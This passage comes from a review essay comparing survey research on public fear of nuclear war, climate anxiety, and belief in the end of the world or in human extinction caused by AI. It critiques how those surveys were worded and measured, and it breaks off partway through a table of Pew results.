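Fiske would have classed Breznitz's last stage as low political efficacy. A man who says "it wouldn't change anything" may be defending himself against fear, or he may be stating a fact about his influence on the Pentagon. To find out which, a researcher would need to know whether he felt powerless before he found the subject frightening, or offer him some real influence and see whether he used it. A few studies measured both denial and efficacy. The last study in a University of Connecticut dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, modelled people's intentions to act and found that denial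 and a sense of power over political events each had a direct effect. If that is right, both explanations can be true.

Another explanation is that most people do little about most political issues. In *People's reactions to nuclear war* (1987), Fiske argued that the gap between horrific beliefs and inaction is "not at all surprising" because citizens respond to other political issues in the same way. Few Americans did anything political beyond voting, and the people who campaigned against nuclear weapons tended to be active on other issues too.

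Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because people did act on some public problems. *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* started from the observation that people acted on their views about the environment but not on their views about the arms race. The researchers surveyed 140 adults on each subject. On both, activists differed from non-activists in how much threat they perceived, how much they knew, whether they thought particular tactics worked, whether they felt morally responsible and what the people around them expected, but not in their belief in collective control. One plausible reason people acted more on the environment is that anyone can sort their rubbish and see that they have done it, while there is no similar household task for arms control.

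The fourth explanation is that inaction was sensible. Fiske argued that staying calm and inactive is "not irrational" if citizens are right that their activism would have no effect. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, used decision theory to trace the inaction to a similar sense that one person's actions make no difference. They added that people who feel this way may also become worse at recognising real threats. If responding to an alarm doesn't change the outcome, people have little reason to learn which alarms are real.

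But whether inaction was sensible depended on whose lives a person counted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year of one woman's letters and donations would have lowered the chance of a nuclear war by one in a hundred million. Her own risk of dying would have fallen by less than the risk she ran by driving a mile to post the letters. But about 240 million people lived in the United States, and if the war would have killed all of them, her efforts would have saved more than two lives on average. She could reasonably have done nothing if she cared only about her own survival, but she would have had a strong reason to write if she also counted everyone else. Fiske stressed, however, that nobody knew whether citizen action would help at all.

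The four explanations predict different things, at least in principle:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Numbing or denial | Signs of fear that people do not report, and more avoidance when someone describes the horrors |
| Low efficacy | Action when people see a step that they can take and that might work |
| Ordinary inattention | The same people inactive on most other public issues |
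| Sensible allocation of worry | More worry among people who think that they can change the outcome |

The evidence for hidden fear was the weakest. Some therapists reported deep dread in their patients, but Fiske noted that some of these patients had chosen a therapist known as a peace activist. Settling the question would have required in-depth interviews with a representative sample, and she concluded that nobody had done them. She also warned her colleagues about false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's own attitudes. A psychologist who sees nuclear war as urgent may therefore mistake a neighbour's calm for suppressed fear.

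Fiske's warning applied to many people in the field. Michaels (2022), in *'Wars Begin in the Minds of Men'*, a history of Cold War psychiatry, describes how psychiatrists' efforts to understand denial were closely tied to their work for the antinuclear movement. Critics still make this complaint. Rühle (2022) argued in *Nuclear Fears* that much of the talk of public apathy about nuclear war expresses campaigners' frustration at winning so little support. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the public was right to be calm.

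Psychologists now also use "psychic numbing" more narrowly to mean a failure to respond to the number of people nuclear weapons would kill. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, lists this numbing among the mechanisms that increase support for nuclear strikes. Those experiments are about insensitivity to other people's deaths, so they don't show that Americans in the 1980s were suppressing fear of their own deaths.

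### People who worried and people who did not

Scott Hamilton and colleagues at Colorado State University took a different approach and sorted people by their general stance towards the threat. Fiske describes five types from their early work, which she treats as preliminary:

| Type | Belief | Reported feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticist | Human goodness will prevent nuclear war | Little worry or anxiety |
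| Hedonist | War is likely, so enjoy life now | Moderate worry and anxiety |
| Altruistic fatalist | War is quite possible and nobody can prevent it, so do good meanwhile | Little anxiety |
| Deterrentist | War is moderately likely | Some worry and anxiety |
| Disarmist | Nuclear weapons must go | The most thought, worry and anxiety |

People who thought war more likely were not always more worried. Hedonists thought it highly probable but were only moderately worried, and fatalists thought it quite possible but were calm. The most worried were the disarmists, who were also the ones with a policy to fight for. This is roughly what we would expect if people worry only about things they might change. It also fits Breznitz's view that hope requires worry, since nobody can hope to prevent something they refuse to think about. Hamilton's team later expanded the list to nine types, but Kause and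 colleagues found that few later studies used it.

In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared ordinary citizens with antinuclear activists and with survivalists, who built shelters, stored food and water and planned how to evacuate their families. Fiske combined their results with those of several other studies.

| | Can citizens prevent a nuclear war? | Can one survive it? | Worry |
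|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults | No | No | Seldom |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Often more than other people |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Little |

Activists in the 1980s thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, far more than most people did. They pictured it concretely, with screaming people, dismembered bodies and miles of rubble. In some studies they reported more worry, anxiety, anger and outrage than other people but less hopelessness. Jerome Frank and Earl Nash had similarly found that fear and anger were the most characteristic emotions of peace activists in the early 1960s. The 1980s activists were otherwise fairly ordinary. Their policy views were only somewhat stronger than the average American's, and many had done no more than write to a member of Congress or give some money.

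Tyler and McGraw found that survivalists rated nuclear war as relatively probable but reported little worry. The survivalists blamed historical forces for the danger, doubted that citizens could influence politics and felt that they had little control over their lives in general. To build shelters, they seem to have needed only the belief that a shelter would work, not a broad sense of control.

Comparing activists with survivalists gives the best evidence from the nuclear era on whether fear moves people to act, and the answer isn't simple. The activists were often the most worried, which counts against the idea that fear paralyses people. But the survivalists said they were less frightened than we would expect if fear were necessary for action. Both groups had nuclear war on their minds (Fiske is inferring this for the survivalists) and believed that some action would help. Fiske argued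 that making an issue salient strengthens whatever response a person already leans towards. After the same news report, one person might go to a rally, another might buy tinned food, and a third might just feel briefly worse.

### Whether hope came before action

The link between efficacy and activism was substantial by social science standards, but nearly all the studies were cross-sectional, so they do not show which came first.

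Some evidence suggests that activists had a sense of efficacy before they took action. They felt in control of their lives in general, and a few letters to Congress are unlikely to have produced that feeling. Their earlier involvement in other causes also suggests that they already had some political confidence. Their family and friends approved of their activism, which could have encouraged both the confidence and the letters.

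The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argued that what people do can also shape what they believe. People who collect petitions notice that passers-by are more likely to read a leaflet after they sign than before. Someone who has signed, perhaps out of politeness, wants a reason for signing, reads the leaflet and may come to believe in the cause. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have already done, predicts this. A sense of powerlessness could grow in a similar way, because a person who would rather not think about nuclear war has a motive to believe that nothing can stop it.

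Hope may also affect who keeps campaigning. Sandman and Valenti thought that millions of people joined the campaign for a nuclear freeze in 1982 because it gave them a believable reason to hope. By 1985 a large share had lost faith in the freeze, and some had stopped campaigning. A researcher who surveyed activists that year would have found hopeful people partly because some of those who had lost hope had left. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have had to measure people's hopes before they joined and keep in touch with those who left.

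Breznitz doubted that activism needed a belief in success. People buy life insurance, he said, because it makes them feel better today, since nobody likes to think about the day it pays out. He therefore suggested that campaigners offer people a way to be a better person now, instead of relying on the claim that each of them could prevent a holocaust. Some of the evidence supports him. Tyler and McGraw's activists believed that citizens had a moral duty to work against nuclear war even though they blamed governments for the danger, and moral responsibility was among the things that distinguished peace and environmental activists from other people. Sandman later criticized the calm majority more bluntly, saying in an interview that people who expect to die in a nuclear war have only a few rational responses, such as dropping everything to prevent it or moving to New Zealand, and that people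 were not behaving that way.

### After the Cold War

Public activism rose and fell much more than people's estimates of the danger. Fiske found that beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little in forty years, apart from a growing expectation of death. Those years included the long lull in activism that Boyer describes. The perceived danger also persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke surveyed 1,301 members of the public for *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (1994), and a majority thought that the new security environment made nuclear war more likely. In those same years, however, the high-school seniors Bachman studied were becoming less worried about nuclear war.

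For *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, Lytle and Karl (2020) surveyed 2,050 Americans online in spring 2018 and 1,479 that summer. They asked respondents how likely they were to be affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 43.7 and 44.2, within the range that Fiske had reported for the Cold War. The average barely changed between the surveys, although Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore during that time. The most common answer was 50, which was labelled as equally likely and unlikely, and some people probably choose it when they have no idea. Estimates fell with age, from about 50 for an eighteen-year-old to 33 for an eighty-year-old, as expected given that older people have fewer years left in which an attack could happen.

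Most respondents had given the subject little thought. At the end of the survey, Lytle and Karl offered links to information about nuclear threats and preparedness, and between 20 and 24 percent of people clicked on at least one. The researchers also measured nuclear apathy using three statements, two about avoiding the subject and one that "there is not much I could do to save my own life". A high score could mean denial, a realistic view of a one-megaton explosion, or both, so the measure can't distinguish between the explanations psychologists were arguing about in 1986.

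Wertsch (2025), in *Nuclear fear and anxiety*, reports that web searches for "nuclear war" jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and again when Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. Traffic to NUKEMAP, a website that shows what a nuclear weapon would do to a chosen place, reached 20 times its normal level and crashed the site several times. The numbers then fell. The surge shows that nuclear war was on people's minds, but not how many were distressed, because curious and terrified people search for the same words.

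Kause and colleagues searched for studies published up to January 2024 and found few on how the invasion had changed people's responses to nuclear weapons. Much of the newer research comes from political scientists, who ask whether the public would approve of a nuclear strike or support a particular policy. Only nine of the 256 articles in the review studied activists, so little recent work can be compared with Tyler and McGraw's. Kause said in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap* that one of the questions that interest her most is what motivates people to join nuclear activism.

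## Climate anxiety surveys, and how they compare with the nuclear ones

In May and June 2021, the polling company Kantar asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, in ten countries including Finland and Nigeria, what they thought and felt about climate change. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) reported that 59 percent were very or extremely worried and that more than 45 percent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Three-quarters found the future frightening, 39 percent were hesitant to have children, and 56 percent agreed that "humanity is doomed".

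If climate change were disrupting the lives of nearly half of all young people, it would be doing far more harm than any of the nuclear surveys found. In Toronto in 1984, only 8 percent of students reported fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day. Before accepting the figure of nearly half, we need to look at who answered the climate survey and how the question was worded.

Kantar found its respondents through online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys in return for points. It told them how long the survey would take but not what it was about, so the invitation did not particularly attract people who cared about the climate. However, only 10,000 of the 15,543 people who began the survey completed it. If some left because the subject bored them, those who finished would be more worried than the panel as a whole.

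Kantar set quotas for age, gender and region, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. Neither step corrects for the absence of people who are not on a panel. Most twenty-year-olds in Finland are online, but in Nigeria or India in 2021 a panel member with a good connection, and sometimes good English, was probably richer and better educated than most people of the same age.

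The 45 percent is also an average of ten national figures, because each country contributed 1,000 people regardless of its population. The national figures ranged from 26 to 74 percent. In three countries, at least 66 percent of respondents reported harm to their daily lives, while the other seven averaged 34 percent. People in poorer countries already hit hard by climate change tended to report more worry and harm.

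### One yes for nine kinds of harm

The 45 percent are the respondents who answered yes to "My feelings about climate change negatively affect my daily life" in the questionnaire that Hickman, Marks and colleagues published as *Poll Questions*. The other options were no and prefer not to say. A note in brackets explained that this meant an effect on at least one of nine things, including sleep, food, schoolwork, relationships, having fun and time in nature. A student who had lost one evening of revision could therefore truthfully say yes, as could one who had not slept properly for a year. The Toronto figures look so much smaller because the researchers there asked how often students felt afraid.

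Some respondents also seem to have said yes to almost everything. In the Philippines, 90 percent said climate change made them feel afraid and 48 percent said it made them feel indifferent, so at least 38 percent said both. It seems unlikely that more than a third of young Filipinos felt both, even though feelings change from day to day. Hickman and colleagues accept that yes-or-no questions can encourage agreement, but reply that respondents agreed more often with the negative statements than with the positive ones, which suggests most were not agreeing at random.

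Worry correlated only weakly with harm to daily life (r = 0.22). Feeling reassured by what governments were doing correlated with harm almost as strongly (r = 0.21), which fits poorly with Hickman and colleagues' argument that government failure contributes to young people's distress. Feeling betrayed by governments did correlate with harm (r = 0.25), but people who judged the government response more harshly were slightly less likely to report harm (r = -0.1). Differences between countries may explain part of these mixed results, since young people in India, for example, trusted governments much more than those in Brazil did.

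Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis. The researchers were as alarmed by their results as John Mack had been by his. They wrote that distress at this level "will negatively affect the mental health" of young people, but acknowledged that they had not measured mental health.

The survey is good evidence that worry about climate change is common among young people in many countries. Other surveys support this, and the worry is not confined to the young. The Office for National Statistics found that about 75 percent of adults in Great Britain were very or somewhat worried. The 45 percent figure is much weaker evidence, and is best read as the share of young people who can think of some way the subject has got them down.

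### A scale made of symptoms

Most researchers who want to measure distress rather than worry use the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, which the psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published in 2020. People rate each of its 13 statements from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always). Eight are about thoughts and emotions, such as having nightmares about climate change, crying because of it or finding it hard to sleep or concentrate. The other five are about daily functioning, including work, schoolwork and having fun with family or friends. None is about how worried or frightened the person is.

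Maya and Leo are invented examples. Maya is a climate lawyer who thinks about emissions all day, expects things to go badly and sleeps soundly. She scores close to 1 on every statement except "My friends say I think about climate change too much". Leo has been depressed since he lost his job. He sleeps badly, cries easily and cannot enjoy company, and on bad nights he reads about floods. Asked whether thinking about climate change makes it difficult to sleep, he may well answer "sometimes". He would then score higher than Maya for climate anxiety, although she thinks about climate change more than he does.

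Leo would also score high on a depression questionnaire, partly because it asks about the same things. Clayton and Karazsia adapted their statements from measures of clinical symptoms. In *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (2024), Gago, Sargisson and Milfont point out that some of the wording is similar. One statement says that concerns about climate change make it hard to have fun with family or friends, and a common depression questionnaire asks people whether they could enjoy the things they did. Someone who can no longer enjoy things is likely to report problems on both items, so the two scales would correlate to some extent even if climate change had never harmed anyone's mental health.

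The Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale, the main alternative, asks how often people have been "bothered" by problems such as worrying too much when they think about the environment. This is closer to asking about anxiety. But the scale is based on a screening questionnaire for generalised anxiety disorder, so it has the same overlap.

People usually score low on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale. In *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* (2026), Küplen, Somogyi and colleagues analysed answers from 435 students at Colorado State University. The students averaged 10.85 on the eight statements about thoughts and emotions, where scores can range from 8 to 40. A student who answered "rarely" to three of the eight and "never" to the rest would score about the same. On the five statements about functioning, where scores can range from 5 to 25, the average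 was 5.9, or about one "rarely" and four "never" answers.

### What the pooled studies found

Several teams have done meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Gago and colleagues pooled 25 studies that used the Climate Change Anxiety Scale and found that people who scored higher tended to have lower wellbeing. Rana, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the relationship of eco-emotions*, focused on people aged 18 to 29 and included studies that used other scales. They found that those with more eco-anxiety (anxiety about the environment in general) tended to have more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress.

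| Pooled by | Outcome | Studies | People | Average r | Likely range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gago and colleagues | Wellbeing | 25 | 15,944 | -0.30 | -0.54 to 0.11 |
| Rana and colleagues | Depression | 21 | 10,776 | 0.29 | -0.06 to 0.57 |
| Rana and colleagues | Anxiety | 33 | 14,692 | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
| Rana and colleagues | Stress | 10 | 6,019 | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.55 |

The first correlation is negative only because a high wellbeing score is good, whereas a high depression score is bad. The ranges in the last column are wide, so a new study could easily find almost no link or a strong one. The similarity between the averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two teams drew on many of the same studies.

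An r of 0.3 means that we can predict a little about someone's mental health from their climate anxiety score. If both scores follow a bell curve and we split 200 people down the middle on each, about 60 of the 100 with more climate anxiety would also be in the more depressed half. A person whose climate anxiety was one standard deviation above the average would, on average, be more depressed than about 62 percent of people. Climate anxiety statistically accounts for 9 percent of the variation in depression (0.3 squared).

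A confounder alone could produce a correlation of this size. If an anxious temperament correlated at 0.55 with each scale, the two scales would correlate at 0.3 (0.55 × 0.55) even if neither affected the other. A correlation of 0.55 is plausible for a depression scale but rather high for a climate scale, so temperament probably explains only part of the link.

Gago and colleagues found some evidence that the overlap in wording matters. The link was stronger in studies that measured symptoms such as depression than in those that measured positive outcomes such as life satisfaction. Overlapping questions would produce this pattern, because the climate scale also asks about symptoms. But climate anxiety may also add unpleasant feelings without reducing pleasant ones. Gago and colleagues consider both explanations but cannot tell from their data which is correct.

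The largest pooled analysis, by Clara Kühner of Leipzig University and her colleagues, combined 94 studies of 170,747 people in 27 countries. *Study*, a press release from the university (Sika, 2025), reports that people with more climate anxiety had lower wellbeing, but also did more for the environment, alone and with others, and gave more support to climate policies.

Kühner's team defined climate anxiety broadly, as anxiety or worry about climate change, so they pooled studies of people like Maya with studies of people like Leo. Some of the correlations varied with the scale researchers used. The worried people may be the ones taking action and the distressed people the ones with poor wellbeing, but an average across such different scales can hide this.

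Dunne (2025), in *What is 'climate anxiety'?*, an explainer for Carbon Brief, describes how the team checked whether climate anxiety was distinct from general anxiety. Climate anxiety was still linked to climate action and to being young or female after the team adjusted for general anxiety. This is evidence that temperament does not fully explain these links, although such adjustments are never complete.

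Peuskens, Detraux and colleagues (2026), in *Association between climate change awareness-related psychological distress and mental health*, reviewed 67 studies, excluding those that measured only worry. They too found weak to moderate links between climate distress and poor mental health, and more climate distress among people with more severe problems. Sixty-one of the 64 studies of the general population measured everything at one time, and only cohort studies, such as Britain's ALSPAC, can show whether the distress or the poor mental health came first. People who are already ill may be most at risk from frightening news, but researchers know the least about them, and only three of the 67 studies looked at psychiatric patients.

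### Is it worry or anxiety that goes with action?

In Spain, Vecina, Alonso-Ferres and Díaz-Silveira (2025), in *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry?*, measured worry and anxiety separately in the same 1,911 adults. They measured eco-worry with five questions, such as how often people had troubling thoughts about the environment, and eco-anxiety with the Hogg scale. They classed scores in the top third of the scale as severe, and found that 45 percent of people had severe worry and 6 percent had severe anxiety. They also asked how willing people were to consume less, accept restrictions and do their bit for the environment.

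| Attitude to environmental groups | People | Severe worry | Severe anxiety | Correlation of worry with willingness to act | Correlation of anxiety with willingness to act | Life satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a member and not interested | 972 | 23% | 3% | 0.62 | 0.27 | 3.33 |
| Would like to join | 832 | 65% | 8% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 3.39 |
| Activist | 107 | 81% | 25% | 0.56 | 0.09 | 3.48 |

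Worry was associated with willingness to act in all three groups, and once the researchers controlled for worry, anxiety did almost nothing to improve the prediction. Activists were as satisfied with their lives as the other participants. Vecina and colleagues conclude that the concept of eco-anxiety adds alarm but nothing useful to that of eco-worry, and that campaigners should talk about worry.

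Their case has two weak points. First, they say that activists did not seem to be eco-anxious, but a quarter of them had severe anxiety, about four times the share in the whole sample. Second, the worry questions overlap with those on willingness to act, just as the anxiety scales overlap with depression questionnaires. A person who says "I am concerned about the impact of my behaviors and lifestyle on the Earth" has nearly said that they would like to change their lifestyle. This overlap biased the comparison in favour of worry.

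A British study, *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion about anxiety. It used surveys of 2,087 adults from 2022 and 2023. People rated how likely they were in the next year to support disruptive but non-violent protests, persuade friends or relatives to cut emissions, and join community action. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with half a point more on this measure of activism, or about a third of a point when the researchers also took anxiety into account. At the same level of concern, people with high anxiety scored 1.23 points higher on activism than people with none.

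The threshold for "high" anxiety was low. The researchers used six statements from the Climate Change Anxiety Scale and counted anyone whose average was above "rarely", so someone who answered "rarely" to five of them and "sometimes" to the sixth would qualify. By this measure, 14 percent of people had high anxiety, 49 percent had mild anxiety and 37 percent had none. The result therefore does not show that people in real distress are the most active.

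Careless answers may also have strengthened the link. A panel member who clicks the middle option every time averages 3 on the anxiety statements, which counts as high, and scores 3 on activism, which is above the average of 2.61. Because few people score high on anxiety, a small number of these respondents could affect the result a lot. The study also measured what people expected to do, which is often more than they end up doing.

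Wolstenholme and colleagues list other conflicting results. In a project covering 32 countries, people with more climate anxiety did more for the environment in 25 countries but were more involved in activism in only 12. In an Australian survey, people who felt anxious or afraid about climate change took less part in collective action, as we would expect if fear paralyses some people.

Küplen and colleagues counted how many of five kinds of action the Colorado students had taken, from saving energy to joining protests. Nightmares, lost sleep and trouble with schoolwork were of almost no use in predicting the total. In the main analysis, the only part of the questionnaire that predicted it was a set of extra statements about behaviour, such as "I recycle" and "I turn off lights", which cover much the same behaviour as the total itself.

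Climate anxiety may go with some kinds of action more than others. *Climate anxiety an important driver for climate action*, from the British research centre CAST, describes a study in which anxiety was unrelated to eating less red meat, even though that does a lot to reduce emissions. Media coverage of storms and heatwaves predicted anxiety in that study, but people's own experience of such weather did not. Kühner's team, by contrast, found more anxiety among people whom climate change had already affected. A survey taken at one time cannot establish the causation implied by "driver" in CAST's title, or by "mediate", which Vecina and colleagues use for their chain from worry to action. Randomized experiments with climate messages are a better test of cause and effect.

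On the whole, worry is linked to action more consistently than distress is, though distress sometimes accompanies action too. The studies do not support a general claim that anxiety stops people from acting, and they offer hardly any more support for the claim that it prompts them to act.

### The two sets of surveys side by side

| | Nuclear surveys, 1960s to 1980s | Climate surveys, 2020s |
|---|---|---|
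| Share worried | 31% of American senior boys worried "often" in 1982; 58% of California students were worried or very worried in 1983 | 59% of people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries were very or extremely worried; 45% of Spanish adults had severe worry |
| Wording | Open questions, lists of possible worries and direct questions | Direct questions about climate change or the environment |
| Sense of influence | Most Toronto students felt they had none; adult activists thought citizens could prevent a war | 56% of people aged 16 to 25 felt powerless |
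| Link to wellbeing | Concern went with interest in public life, despair with low self-esteem and poor mental health | Worry had little or no link to life satisfaction; scales of distress and impairment correlated at about 0.3 with depression, anxiety and stress |
| Link to action | Few people acted; activists often worried more than others | Worry went with willingness to act; results for anxiety conflict |
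| Who worries most | Teenagers more than adults; evidence on social class conflicts | Younger adults, women, people on the left and people in poorer countries |

The first row is the least reliable. Its figures of 59 and 31 percent don't show that young people today are more frightened than their parents' generation was, because the 31 percent counts only those who worried "often" and comes from a question in a long list of national problems. The closest match is between two questions about the end of humanity. In 1982, about 36 percent of American seniors expected annihilation in their lifetime. In 2021, 46 percent of young Americans agreed that climate change made them think humanity was doomed. But "doomed" gives no date and can be a figure of speech, and the 2021 question came after several others about sadness, fear and despair. These differences could account for the ten-point gap.

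Comparisons within a single survey are safer, because the same people answered both questions. Worry was much more common than distress in both periods. In Toronto, 63 percent of students rated nuclear war a very important worry, and 8 percent felt fear or anxiety almost every day. In Spain, 45 percent of respondents reported severe worry about the environment, and 6 percent reported severe anxiety. The exact ratios depend on the cutoffs researchers chose, but no plausible cutoff would make distress as common as worry.

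In both periods, findings about wellbeing also depended on what researchers counted as fear. Studies of people who thought often about the threat found little harm, and studies whose scales included hopelessness or symptoms found more. The parallel is not exact, because Diamond and Bachman's "despair" was a belief that humanity would not survive, whereas the climate scales measure lost sleep and trouble at work, and a person can have either without the other. Few climate researchers have separated hopelessness from worry as Diamond and Bachman did. Hickman and colleagues did ask about doom, but they combined the answers with those about six other gloomy thoughts, including the belief that people have failed to look after the planet, which a hopeful campaigner would share.

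In 2005, the psychologist Maria Ojala studied teenagers' worry about the environment. According to Gago and colleagues, she found two groups who both worried a great deal, one with low wellbeing and one with high. The group with high wellbeing felt more meaning, hope and anger, and had more trust in environmental organisations. Meaning best distinguished the two groups. The teenagers with high wellbeing resemble the California students who worried most about nuclear war, had good self-esteem and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. We don't know in either case whether hope protected the teenagers or whether happier teenagers found it easier to hope.

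Younger people worried more in both periods, and this appears in enough different surveys that question wording is unlikely to explain it. Sex differences are less consistent. Women report more climate anxiety than men, but the boys and girls Bachman surveyed gave similar answers to the nuclear questions.

The link between worry and action is the hardest to compare, because climate and nuclear researchers mostly counted different actions. Many climate studies count household steps, such as eating less meat or turning the heating down, which had no equivalent for people who feared nuclear war. Nothing people do at home makes an AI catastrophe less likely either, so climate studies of household behaviour are a poor guide to what people who worry about AI will do, and studies of protest and persuasion are a better one.

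## Surveys of belief in the end of the world and in extinction by AI

The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan studied what people believe about the end of the world from any cause, whereas research on nuclear war and climate change has measured how people feel about one particular threat. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), published in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, they developed a questionnaire of 25 statements through six pilot studies of 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. In mid-2025 they gave it to 1,409 American adults, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis.

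*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9 percent of 1,409 participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Younger people were more likely to agree, except among evangelical Protestants and Muslims. The participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Some of these groups are a small part of the population, so the national share may be somewhat different, although other national polls have found that between 29 and 39 percent of Americans think they are living in the end times.

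These people meant different things by the end of the world. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, some the destruction of the planet by a comet or solar flare, and others the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Someone who expects Christ to return in the 2040s is counted in Billet's 28.9 percent but does not believe in an existential risk. The 36 percent of high-school seniors who expected "nuclear or biological annihilation" in 1982 agreed with a much more specific statement.

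### Five beliefs about the end

Earlier researchers mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet's team measured five separate beliefs about the end of the world, and asked each participant about one kind of global risk, chosen at random from five: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was (perceived risk) and how much of its harm they could put up with (tolerated risk). They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, which meant spending a tenth of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, or overthrowing the government and social order.

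| Dimension | A high score means believing that | What went with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The end will come soon | More perceived risk and more support for extreme action |
| Human cause | Human actions will bring it about | More perceived risk and, by most accounts, more support for extreme action |
| Divine cause | God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Less support for extreme action |
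| Personal control | One can influence what happens | More tolerated risk and more support for extreme action |
| Good ending | The end will turn out to be a good thing | More tolerated risk and more support for extreme action |

Human and divine cause are separate dimensions because a person can believe in both. Someone who expects a nuclear war to fulfil a prophecy, for example, would score high on each. Participants of every religion and of none mostly agreed that humans would play a part, but differed much more over God's role. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims scored high on divine cause and on a good ending, while nonreligious people scored very low on both.

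In this survey, people who think the world will end soon rated the risks as more severe and were readier to support drastic measures. *Apocalypse now?*, a press release from Billet's university, UC Irvine, describes people who think the end is near and caused by humans as the strongest supporters of action, and those who think divine forces control it as less willing. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, links belief in a human cause only to perceived risk. The evidence linking support for action to belief in a near end or a divine cause is therefore firmer. The difference between those two beliefs makes sense if people act when they think action could work, because voting or spending can't change a divine plan.

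People who expected a good ending supported extreme action more than others did, which puzzled the researchers. The link remained after accounting for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Part of the explanation may be that some of the "extreme actions", such as overthrowing the government, would appeal to someone who looks forward to the fall of the present order. The greater tolerance of risk among people who expect a good ending is easier to understand. Billet told DW that people who think they have a role to play, and that a utopia will follow, can bear threats that distress others. Five earlier studies covered by PsyPost similarly found that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul accepted end-of-the-world scenarios more readily than people who did not.

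These beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in perceived risk and 16 percent of the variation in tolerated risk, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). That is a fairly strong link by the standards of survey research. The researchers controlled for neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions easily, so an anxious temperament is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the influence could run the other way, because someone who already thinks that nuclear war and AI are severe dangers has good reason to think the end is near.

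Support for extreme action is also a poor measure of whether people will do useful work. In the 1980s, Diamond and Bachman found that students who expected annihilation tended to be politically alienated. This finding and Billet's can both be true, because an alienated person who never votes may readily say they support overthrowing the government. Billet's participants did not have to act on their answers, and most people who warn about existential risk are not hoping for martial law.

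Billet's data don't support his claim in the press release that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. His participants who expected the world to end soon wanted more action, and Kühner's team found that people with more climate anxiety did more for the environment.

The study provides only indirect evidence about AI. About 280 people, a fifth of the sample, answered questions about technological risks, which included disinformation as well as AI. Extinction by AI would clearly have a human cause, so we might expect people who believe in it to support strong measures. But probably few of them feel much personal control over what a handful of companies build.

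### How many Americans expect AI to destroy humanity

In a late October 2025 poll for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely various predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Twenty percent thought it very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 34 percent thought it somewhat likely (53 percent combined, because of rounding).

The answers to the other predictions suggest that many people had not thought the matter through. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent must have called both likely, although the two predictions are hard to reconcile. In the same poll, only 47 percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so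 at least 6 percent thought that AI would probably destroy humanity but did not call its effect mostly negative.

Some of this comes from the form of the question. Respondents chose from four levels of likelihood, and the published results show no "not sure" option, so people with no opinion had to pick one of the four. "At some point" could also mean in a thousand years.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a much lower figure. The Argument, the magazine where Lakshya Jain directs political data, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The samples and wording of the two surveys differed, so belief in extinction by AI probably did not halve in seven months. If such differences can move the figure from 53 to 27 percent, many of the people who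 report the belief do not hold it firmly.

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity, and concern fell and then rose again while AI kept improving. In an early poll of 20,810 adults, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 percent in November 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults, and 36 percent around the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) then found a rise between March and June 2025.

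Pew Research Center has the longest regular series, but its question is not about extinction. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives these results:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
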